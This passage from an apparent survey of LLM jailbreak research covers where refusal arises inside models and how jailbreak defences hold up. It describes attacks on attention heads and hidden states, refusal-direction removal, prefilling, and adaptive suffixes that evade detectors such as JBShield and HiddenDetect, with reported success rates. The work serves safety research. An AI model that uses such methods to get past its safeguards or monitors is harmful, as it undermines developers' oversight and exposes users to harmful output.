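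Weng and colleagues also inserted attention outputs from a harmful request into the model while it processed a harmless one. In Gemma4-12B, this raised refusals of 100 harmless requests from 14 to 58. When they also reset selected later MLPs to their original outputs, refusals fell to 16. In Qwen3-8B, refusals rose from 11 to 39 and fell to 14 after the reset. In Qwen3.5-9B, inserting the attention outputs had no effect on refusals.

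These interventions are evidence for a path from attention to later MLPs in some models, but they don't establish exact locations. In Gemma, resetting a random set of later MLPs blocked 74% of the shift towards refusal, compared with 82% for the selected set. In a follow-up on separate requests, Weng and colleagues chose attention layers in the middle of the network, such as layers 16 to 19 in Qwen3-8B, so the experiment didn't test the very early layers where classifiers first succeed.

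*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. The model detects harm in its middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grows towards the last layers. The directions for harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 had an effect that faded within about two layers and never reached the output.

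Other results are harder to reconcile. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights linked to refusal from short runs of layers in three models. In each model, removing them from a few consecutive layers between the middle third and the upper half of the network was enough to make refusal collapse. But when *C-ΔΘ* (2026) traced refusal to MLP weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it selected mostly layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. An account with separate steps for recognition and refusal can fit this result too, by assigning recognition to the early layers and refusal to the final layer. This flexibility weakens the account, because few locations would count as evidence against it.

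### Models that stop at an early layer

In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) found that models that stopped early were harder to attack, although one might expect them to be easier to attack if late layers produce refusal. They used versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B that can answer after layer 15, 18 or 21 instead of all 32. A small module added at each exit was trained to imitate the full model's output, and the original weights stayed fixed. They then searched for an adversarial suffix against each exit, using 50 requests from each of two benchmarks.

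The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Where the model stops | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, AdvBench | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 31.0% |
| Layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 61.4% |
| Layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 62.6% |
| Full model | 28% | 28% | 62.1% |

Najmuldeen and Mousavi attribute the early exits' resistance largely to their lower capability. This is convincing at layer 15, where the model barely beats guessing on MMLU. At layer 18, it does about as well as the full model on MMLU but much worse on HellaSwag (58% against 79%), which tests choosing plausible continuations of text. Writing a usable harmful answer probably depends more on the ability HellaSwag tests, so low capability could still explain most of the resistance at layer 18.

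Llama-2-7B was about as easy to attack at every depth. Its attack success rate rose only from 36% at layer 15 to 44% for the full model on HarmBench, and from 46% to 54% on AdvBench. Each increase is four requests out of 50. Najmuldeen and Mousavi infer that whatever the suffixes exploit in this model is already present early in the network.

The experiment can't locate refusal, because an attack can fail either because the model refuses or because it is unable to give a harmful answer, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two. The experiment also covers only one type of attack. The paper calls the underlying models "pretrained" in one place and "safety-aligned" in another, so it is unclear how much safety training they had. But the results undermine any general rule that attacks work by exploiting early layers, or that computation in later layers makes a model safer.

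### What "deep" can mean

Safety training affects more than the shallow layers. Information about harm appears within the first few layers, but much of the evidence suggests that the network turns it into refusal in the middle or late layers. Zhao and colleagues' removal test is compatible with this, since a model without some of its early layers may fail to recognise the harm.

Jailbreaks can interfere at either step. Weng and colleagues compared several attacks and found that one, which disguises requests inside other tasks, left only a weak sign of harm for their classifiers to detect. PAIR and AutoDAN left a stronger sign, but the MLPs still contributed little to refusal. A text prompt can thus disrupt computation late in the network even though it enters at the input.

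The attention head that mattered most in Llama-2-7B-Chat is in layer 2. An attack on it would count as "deeper" in Wu and colleagues' sense, even though layer 2 is near the bottom of the network.

Refusal can also be computed late in the network but mostly around the start of the answer. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, Weng and colleagues found that the MLPs contributed little to refusal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but that their contribution jumped just before the first word of the answer. Most of the late layers' measured contribution to refusal comes at this position, which is also in the part of the reply that a prefilling attack replaces.

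## Why a defence at the input cannot see an attack inside the network

A jailbreak prompt enters the model as text but can disrupt computation in any layer. A defence that reads only the text cannot observe that computation. Suppose a filter gives a verdict V(x) on a request x. The model's reply depends on x and on any change δ that an attacker makes to the hidden states while the model runs. Because V depends only on x, the filter gives the same verdict with or without the attack, whatever the size of δ or the layer it affects.

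This argument holds without any experiment and applies to every filter of this kind, however accurate. But it doesn't show that the attack will succeed, because the filter may still reject the request. Someone who can change hidden states doesn't need to disguise a harmful request, and a good filter catches a plain request for bomb-making instructions. To get past such a filter, the attacker must also be able to run the model without it.

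People who can change a model's hidden states have usually downloaded the model, so they can run it without the input filter, which is a separate program. They could then use an ordinary jailbreak prompt too. The filter fails because the attacker controls the computer, so an attack inside the network is no better than an ordinary prompt at avoiding the filter.

Unlike a defence at the input, a filter that reads the finished reply can catch the results of an attack on hidden states, because the reply depends on δ. This works only if the attacker can't switch the filter off.

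### Token dropping when the attacker controls the model

RA-LLM judges a request by how the model replies to copies of it with some tokens dropped, so it is not quite a text filter. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker adds text to a harmful question and that the model would usually refuse the question without that text. An attacker who changes the model's hidden states can make it answer the plain question, which breaks the second assumption.

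The outcome then depends on when the change is active. If it is active only while the model writes the final reply, the check works normally. The model refuses the plain request, so the program rejects it.

If the change is also active during the check, the copies go through a model that has largely stopped refusing. Suppose the model normally refuses half of the damaged copies and the change lowers this to 5%. The vote amplifies that drop, so at the default settings the chance of rejection falls from 99% to 0.3%. The theorem doesn't help, because it requires the model to refuse most of the damaged copies when padding replaces the attack.

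An attacker who runs their own copy of the model can also skip the check, because RA-LLM is a separate program that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Layer editing and attacks recomputed for the edited model

Nobody can leave out LED in the same way, because the defence is in the weights. But an attacker could use the original model if it is still available, as it is for both models that Zhao and colleagues edited. LED can therefore affect such an attacker only if the developer releases the edited version alone.

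The argument about V(x) doesn't show whether LED would then work. LED edits the weights, which changes the hidden states, so an attack prepared on the original model may no longer work. But an attacker who has the edited model can prepare the attack again on it. Only an experiment can show whether the new attack succeeds, and testing the old one is a much weaker check.

Researchers have run such experiments on other defences that change a model's internals. The attack was usually "abliteration", the removal of the refusal direction, and the results were mixed. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), abliteration cut the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, in one case to 13.6%. Models retrained to give extended refusals still refused more than 90% of the time. The ordinary models stayed fully coherent after the attack, but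 none of the retrained ones did.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) recalculated the refusal direction after applying each rival defence. Its score is higher when a model keeps more of its refusal behaviour. Abliteration lowered the score of an undefended Llama-3-8B from 10.0 to 5.7. The paper's own defence raised the score after the attack by 2.2 points, about half of that loss. On Gemma-2-9B, the same defence raised it by 14.7 points, so one method can give very different results on two models of similar size.

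A defence's good result may also depend on which version of the attack it was tested against. *INSEP* (2026) argues that earlier defences strengthen refusal against one estimated direction but leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart in the hidden states, so an attacker can estimate a new direction that works. It also describes a defence that withstood the removal of a single direction but failed against a more elaborate attack of the same type. LED could do well or badly against these stronger attacks.

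### Hidden states that no prompt produces

A model that was safe on every possible prompt could still be open to attacks on its hidden states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a vector to the hidden states almost always produces states that no prompt could produce.

The proof starts from the fact that a model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one hidden state at a given layer and token position. These states are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector v with strength λ to a state r gives

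r̃ = r + λv.

If another prompt produces a state r′ equal to r̃, the squared distance ‖r′ − r̃‖² is zero. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Since there are only finitely many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

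The result covers vectors calculated from a model's own average hidden states, such as the refusal direction. It assumes that the model started from random weights, training took a finite number of steps, and the functions in its MLPs are analytic.

The theorem covers only exact matches, which limits what it shows about behaviour. Even adding a vector too small to change a word of the reply would create states that no prompt produces exactly. A prompt might still produce a state close enough to an altered one to have the same effect, but Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them.

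Their experiments suggest that the gap matters in practice. They tested an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states it produces, using three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. It worked on ordinary hidden states but failed at the first token for all the altered ones, which were far from any state a token could produce. In one of the models, long prompts that overcame refusal moved the hidden states further from the altered ones, so attacks through the prompt and attacks on the hidden states seem to work differently.

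Mishra and colleagues also compared two attacks, one that removes the refusal direction and one that only fixes the first word of the reply. They tested both on 572 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases. On six ordinary chat models, fixing the first word succeeded 77% to 99.7% of the time and removing the direction succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The seventh model was a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's hidden states while the model learns to behave safely. Fixing the first word never succeeded on this model, but removing the direction succeeded 91% of the time.

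Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence of resistance to the other. Mishra and colleagues emphasise the reverse mistake of treating a successful internal attack as proof that users could do the same with a prompt.

### The attention-head result

In March 2026, Wu and colleagues reported an attack that intervenes on a model's attention heads. With full access to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it succeeded on 81% to 91% of requests. Without an attack, the models gave unsafe replies to 1% to 10% of requests in five of the six tests and to 29% in the other. This is good evidence that safety training left these models open to such interventions. The evidence that these attacks are better than earlier ones is weaker.

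The new attack beat its best rival by 28 and 19 percentage points in the two tests on Llama-3.1-8B, by 11 and 1 on Qwen1.5-7B, and by 6 and 7 on DeepSeek-7B. These margins average 12 points, although the abstract gives the improvement as 14%. Each benchmark has only 100 requests, so chance could easily account for the smaller margins. The success rates of the four text attacks are all multiples of 1/30, after rounding, which suggests that Wu and colleagues ran those attacks on only 30 requests per test. If so, the best rival in the 28-point comparison succeeded on 17 of 30 requests, though the next-best rival, at 55%, was no closer to the new attack.

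Wu and colleagues' own results don't follow their rule that attacks become more effective as they enter deeper into the model. On Llama and DeepSeek, two of the three rival attacks that change hidden states did worse than AutoDAN, which only changes the prompt, in every test. The third did better than AutoDAN in five of the six tests. How well an attack is designed seems to matter at least as much as where it enters.

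To check that the replies were relevant, Wu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each reply was to the request. But a refusal that repeats the request can also score well. On one benchmark, Llama scored 0.84 under attack, but it also scored 0.84 without an attack, when it gave unsafe replies to only 1% of requests. The measure therefore can't show whether a reply would help anyone do harm.

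#### No test against either defence

According to the introduction, the attack consistently works against "composite defenses" and resists existing defences. But the paper reports no experiments with token dropping, layer editing or any other added defence. All its results come from models as their developers released them.

The missing experiment matters much less for token dropping, since an attacker with full access can skip the check, but for LED it is the only way to find out whether deeper attacks defeat it. Wu and colleagues also cite Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction as a sign that embedding-level attacks are fragile, although that work showed how easily an internal change can disable refusal. The claim that deeper attacks succeed against these defences therefore has no direct test behind it. The claim that earlier attacks fail has been only partly tested, since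 Zhao and colleagues tested LED only on text prompts.

#### "Deeper" means a different component

The heads that Wu and colleagues identify as critical are concentrated around layer 7 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and around layer 5 in Qwen1.5-7B. Only DeepSeek has most of them in its middle and upper layers, although Wu and colleagues write in the abstract that deeper attention layers are more vulnerable. LED edits early layers too, so it acts at about the same depth as many of these heads.

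Wu and colleagues also found that "Head 31" stood out in all three models, and they suggest that it gathers safety information just before the model produces its output. If 31 is the head's number within its layer, this doesn't follow, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and a higher number doesn't put a head closer to the output.

### Easier attacks for someone with the weights

The strongest objection to treating the attention-head attack as a new danger is that anyone able to carry it out already has easier options. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 downloadable models against nine ways of tampering with them, including accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how full and convincing the answers were. For each model and attack, they searched for the settings that did the most harm while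 lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by at most a tenth.

Each model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The strongest attacks were mostly forms of fine-tuning, and the most effective attack produced an average score of 0.84 across the models. An attack on the embeddings while the model runs was comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues didn't test interventions on attention heads, and their scores are not comparable with the success rates in Wu and colleagues' paper. Fine-tuning also changes the model permanently, so an attacker can share the altered model with people who have no technical skill.

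Without the limit on lost ability, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible cut its accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%. A model that has lost this much accuracy may comply with harmful requests but be of little use. Wu and colleagues report no test of general ability under their attack.

The objection is convincing about how much the attack adds to what a malicious user can do. The main reply is that developers can also use such attacks before a release to find out what safety training has left unprotected. Wu and colleagues say this is the intended use. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this testing to designing buildings to withstand several times the load they are likely to bear.

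The study tested the idea on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. On 64 of them, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of this knowledge as the best of five text attacks. On 60, it recovered at least as much as private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate, though not a guaranteed upper limit, of how badly a model might fail against text attacks its developer had not seen.

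The evidence for attacks on hidden states is weaker. Their success correlated with the success of ordinary text attacks, but for the institute's private attacks, Che and colleagues highlight clear correlations only with harmless fine-tuning and with pruning, which deletes some of the weights. They repeated the study with jailbreaks on nine models, too few to establish a reliable correlation between tampering and text attacks. All the models were versions of Llama-3-8B, and none of the attacks targeted individual attention heads.

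These findings are compatible with the proof by Mishra and colleagues, which rules out exact matches between hidden states but not a correlation in success rates across models. The two rates can still be far apart, as they were for the model that resisted a fixed first word every time but gave way to 91% of internal attacks. A developer can use an internal attack to look for weaknesses, but can't use its success rate to predict how often users' prompts will succeed.

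*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes several existing defences based on findings about attention heads, including one that rescales the outputs of heads vulnerable to jailbreaks and one that restricts safety fine-tuning to heads where it conflicts least with the model's language ability. Wu and colleagues recommend strengthening the heads they found, separately for each model, but didn't test whether this makes a model harder to attack.

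## How defences fare when the attacker knows them

Most tests of RA-LLM and LED used attacks that were not designed to defeat either defence. Cao and colleagues' adaptive tests of RA-LLM were weak, and Zhao and colleagues reported none for LED.

A test on a fixed set of attacks can only underestimate what an attacker could achieve. If S is the set of attacks tested and U is the set of all attacks available to the attacker, then

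max ASR(a) for a in S ≤ max ASR(a) for a in U,

because S is part of U. The attacker chooses after the defence is in place, so the right-hand side is what matters for security. The fixed test gives a minimum, and doesn't show how far above it the true value lies.

Nasr and colleagues give reasons to expect a large gap. Developers often build a defence using known attacks, for instance as training examples, and it may then block few others. When developers do search for new attacks, they usually run a standard method with a modest computing budget and don't adapt it to the defence. Image-classifier researchers learned this long ago, when variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image-classifier defences were a decade ago.

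### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. They used four kinds of attack: a gradient-based method, a language model that proposes attacks and learns from their scores through reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising candidates, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and gave it a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need.

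| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Further training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |
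| Secret check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, a related problem. RPO adds to the prompt a piece of text that its developers optimised against known attacks. The reinforcement learning attack got past it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without RPO, which suggests that it blocked particular prompts without fixing the model's weakness.

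The MELON defence runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this check and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the defence secret would have helped a little.

On a selected subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants succeeded in all of them. The human figure counts a case as broken if anyone in the competition broke it, so it reflects the group's combined success, not a typical user's. When attacking filters, the search also received each filter's confidence score, an advantage that a provider could remove. Nasr and colleagues still see filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

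### Circuit Breakers

Circuit Breakers is the most relevant of the 12 because it works inside the network. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, set out to make a model unable to continue a harmful answer, whatever had led it to start one. They fine-tuned models on two collections of text. One contained harmful material, including harmful answers without the requests that had prompted them. The other contained ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3-8B, additional refusals. The training minimises

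L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖g − g′‖,

where h and h′ are the hidden states of the original and the retrained model on harmful text, and g and g′ are their hidden states on the other collection. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore turns the hidden states for harmful text away from those that used to produce it, and the second keeps the model's other behaviour unchanged. When the retrained model begins a harmful answer, its internal processing should break down, and the answer with it.

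This defence is deep in both the output and the network, because it can act at any point in a reply and targets layers 10 and 20. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 84.9% to 3.3%. The average success rate across nine attacks and a no-attack test fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's MT-Bench score barely changed, but the model refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

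A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for attacks on the input embeddings, where Zou and colleagues had found 15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Such attacks mainly concern downloadable models, but Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% with text attacks too, using requests from HarmBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues had used.

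Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign to training on a fixed set of attacks, which they say doesn't generalise. This explanation fits Circuit Breakers poorly, because it was trained on harmful content rather than attack prompts. Zou and colleagues found that its protection against a category of harm depended largely on how closely the training data resembled that category, so attacks may instead succeed by leading the model to harmful text unlike anything in the training set. Neither study tested this directly.

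### What JBShield and HiddenDetect measure

A defence can monitor the hidden states instead of changing them. Zou and colleagues also tried this, using a small classifier that checked the hidden state of every token in the reply and stopped the model when it detected harm. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the average attack success rate in five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for Circuit Breakers. They pointed out that the attackers in these tests didn't know about the classifier.

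JBShield, which Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *JBShield*, checks the request before the model replies. It uses two directions in the hidden states. The "toxic" direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful requests. The defender estimates each direction from 30 pairs of examples, at the layer where the two groups differ most. For a new request, JBShield calculates

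s_toxic = cos(h − μ_harmless, v_toxic) and s_jailbreak = cos(k − μ_harmful, v_jailbreak),

where h and k are the last token's hidden states at the two chosen layers, each μ is an average over example prompts, and each v is one of the two directions. It flags the request only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score but a low jailbreak score, and JBShield leaves it to the model to refuse. When it detects a jailbreak, a second component strengthens the toxic direction and weakens the jailbreak direction so that the model itself gives a safe reply.

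Across nine attacks and five models, JBShield classified 95% of prompts correctly, and its second component cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. However, the toxic direction doesn't always indicate harm. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues put harmless content into 850 jailbreak prompts, Mistral-7B's toxic score was still above the threshold for 692 of them, while Llama-2-7B's was above it for only 23.

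*HiddenDetect* (2025) describes a detector for models that process images and text, though researchers have since used it on text-only models. The detector builds a vector from words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", and measures how closely the last token's hidden states align with that vector at several layers. It flags the prompt if the alignment is strong enough. The method assumes that a refusal signal remains in the hidden states even when a jailbreak prevents the refusal. In one vision-language model, the hidden states for harmful prompts had begun to shift towards refusal by layer 10, and were easiest to distinguish from those for harmless prompts at layers 22 to 24.

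Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, use hidden states to guide a more drastic intervention, skipping the layers where a prompt most resembles known jailbreaks. On a Llama model whose refusal behaviour had been removed, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

Detectors of this kind can do much worse on unfamiliar data even when nobody is targeting them. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues tested JBShield and HiddenDetect on a fixed benchmark of jailbreak prompts. JBShield was 72% accurate and HiddenDetect was 67% accurate.

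### Text attacks aimed at the detectors

In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar used text suffixes to attack JBShield on Llama-3-8B. They assumed the attacker had full access to the model and the detector while preparing the attack. They say JBShield's developers had reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive attack on this model without describing the attack in detail or releasing its code.

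Suffixes that Derya and Sunar designed only to weaken the model's refusals rarely got past the JBShield detector, with success rates of 1% to 6%. When they also took the detector into account, the rate rose to 53.4% in the strongest of the main tests. That is 47 of the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix, out of 100 originally tried. All 88 suffixes still had a high jailbreak score, but JBShield flagged none of them because it also requires a toxic score above its threshold, and none reached it.

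With JBShield's second component active, 30.7% of the suffixes still succeeded. Re-estimating the directions from more or fewer examples left the attack's success rates against the detector between 44% and 64%.

A month later, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested HiddenDetect and three other detectors that use a model's internals. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then optimised text suffixes to evade it. HiddenDetect had caught 83% of unadapted suffix attacks, but it caught 4% of the adapted ones on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B.

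| Detector | Detected, Llama-2-7B | Successful and undetected, Llama-2-7B | Detected, Vicuna-7B | Successful and undetected, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

MTK, in the last row, is the detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose as a replacement.

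### The replacement detectors

#### MTK

MTK compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. If the three closest reference prompts are harmful and the fourth is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 4. An ordinary question should have harmless neighbours at every layer. A jailbreak tends to be near harmful prompts in some layers and move towards harmless ones in later layers. MTK flags sequences of ranks that look unusual for a harmless prompt, and training it requires no examples of jailbreaks.

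Against ten attacks that didn't target it, MTK was the best of eight detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of attack and model. It mistakenly flagged 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, compared with 6% for HiddenDetect. This comparison may slightly overstate MTK's advantage. The paper says its reference and test prompts come from different datasets, but both include prompts from AdvBench and from OR-Bench, the source of the alarming but harmless prompts.

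The adaptive results are promising but uncertain. All nine detection rates for the main attack on Llama-2-7B are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, which suggests that each comes from about 21 attacks, although the paper describes a test set of 500. If there were 21 attacks, a rate of 76% means 16 were detected, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 92%. The paper also calculates the share of attacks that succeed undetected by multiplying two rates, which assumes that evading the detector and jailbreaking the model are independent. If they aren't, the 17% for Llama 2 could be as high as 24%.

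Ranks change in jumps, so a gradient-based search can't target them directly, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used approximations instead. A defence can look strong in such a test because the search works poorly, as happened with RA-LLM's random deletions. The reinforcement learning and human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study don't depend on gradients, so they would be a harder test.

#### RTV

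Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield, called RTV, measures how closely hidden states align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the input. That gives 15 numbers, which form a vector f. RTV then calculates how far f is from the typical values for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, using

d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the average for one of the two groups and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together within it. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. As with JBShield, a plain harmful request can pass because the model should refuse it.

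RTV detected all 164 suffixes that Derya and Sunar had prepared against JBShield, but this was another test using fixed attacks. When they designed new attacks against RTV, the best one succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Many attempts reached the step limit, so an attacker who allowed more steps might do better. Derya and Sunar consider this unlikely for most requests, because the successful attempts finished early and the attacker's two goals, weakening the refusal and keeping the hidden states normal-looking, conflict.

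The 7% applies only to suffixes. RTV caught every prompt from five of nine standard attacks, but only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, which are fluent text. An attacker who knew a model relied on RTV could use PAIR. Derya and Sunar acknowledge this weakness, and they also note that they tested only one model and no attacks on embeddings. They cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which embedding attacks defeated detectors that apply a similar distance measure to the hidden states themselves.

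#### Sentinel

Liu, He and colleagues propose a third detector, Sentinel, which feeds the hidden states of several layers into a small classifier. An adaptive text attack always evaded a version that used a single layer, but succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full version. The abstract reports a detection accuracy of more than 94% "under adversarial attacks", which can't describe this test. Another attack failed, but Liu, He and colleagues had required it to keep the model's hidden states close to those of a refusal, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

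The teams that developed MTK, RTV and Sentinel ran all these adaptive tests themselves. JBShield's developers also reported 0% in their own adaptive test, but another team's attack succeeded against the defence.

### Depth and resistance are separate properties

A text prompt can change hidden states in any layer, including those that a detector monitors. A text attack can therefore defeat a defence deep in the network.

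Preparing the suffixes against JBShield and HiddenDetect required the model's weights and full details of the detector. These experiments don't show whether suffixes prepared on a downloadable model would still evade a detector on a hosted one. The reinforcement-learning attack on Circuit Breakers is more worrying in this respect because it learns from scores and needs no gradients.

Monitoring several layers seems to help, at least in the comparison between the two versions of Sentinel, but it isn't enough on its own. HiddenDetect caught none of the adapted attacks on Vicuna. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this failure to monitoring a single layer, but by their own description HiddenDetect combines measurements from several. The number and position of the layers may matter less than what a detector measures and whether an attacker can change that measurement without losing the harmful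 answer.

Defences that act on the input did no better, as the results for RPO show. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, but RA-LLM and LED were not among them. LED's changes to the network's weights are no reason to expect it to withstand an adaptive attacker better than random token dropping does.

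## Defences meant to reach further into the reply and the network

Neither RA-LLM nor LED trains a model to abandon a harmful reply it has already begun. Since 2024, several teams have tried to train models to do this, or to add a check that stops such replies partway. Others have tried to make refusal depend on more of the network, so that an attacker can't remove it by disabling a few parts.

### Training on replies that turn back

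Qi and colleagues trained a model on what they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The training minimises

−log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎),

which makes the refusal more probable after the harmful opening. In half of the cases k was zero, and in the other half it was anywhere from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent, because it breaks off in the middle of an instruction and refuses.

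Llama-2-7B-Chat's original training process wasn't public, so the researchers fine-tuned the finished model on 256 of these examples. To preserve its other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the reply fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
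| Suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling, second benchmark | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That benchmark doesn't test for needless refusals. The fixed openings were also all well within the 100 tokens that the training covered.

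### What happens after longer openings

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings. They collected harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, used the first part of each as the start of a model's reply, and checked whether the next 50 tokens contained a refusal phrase.

With 25 fixed tokens, the refusal rate of ordinary safety-trained models on AdvBench fell from about 100% to below 10%. These models included OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted short openings better, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These figures look worse than those of Qi and colleagues partly because this test counted any reply without a refusal phrase, which may be incoherent or only mildly harmful, while Qi and colleagues counted only replies that their judge gave the highest rating for harm.

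Training on recovery examples helped, but less as the harmful opening grew longer. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma-2-9B model with this training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused 0% to 1.3%. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that such training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. That is a little harsh if the Gemma model's training also used openings of up to 100 tokens, because refusing about half the time after 500 would show that it learned something more general than the examples.

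The other two findings are more damaging. AutoDAN, which disguises the request in fluent text, succeeded 94% of the time against the retrained Gemma model and 92% against the original. Training a model to return to refusing partway through a reply apparently helps little when the model doesn't detect that the reply is harmful. The training was also easily undone, as 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the retrained model's refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%.

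Qi and colleagues had found that their retrained Llama model lost less of its safety than the original when they fine-tuned both on harmless data. The two results are compatible if a model can keep refusing plain requests after losing the ability to recover from a harmful opening.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

To counter its own attack on refusals that are already under way, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proposes training on refusals interrupted by harmful passages. For each refusal, the method considers 32 random places for a 50-token harmful passage and gives each resulting text τ a score,

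Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ).

H is the average per-token log-probability that the model assigns to continuing the harmful answer. R is the same average for the most likely of four stock refusals. The method picks the text with the highest score, where the model is most likely to continue the harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse from there. Because the scores come from the current model, training keeps shifting to the places where the model is still weakest.

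The paper compared this with fine-tuning on plain refusals and with a version of Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

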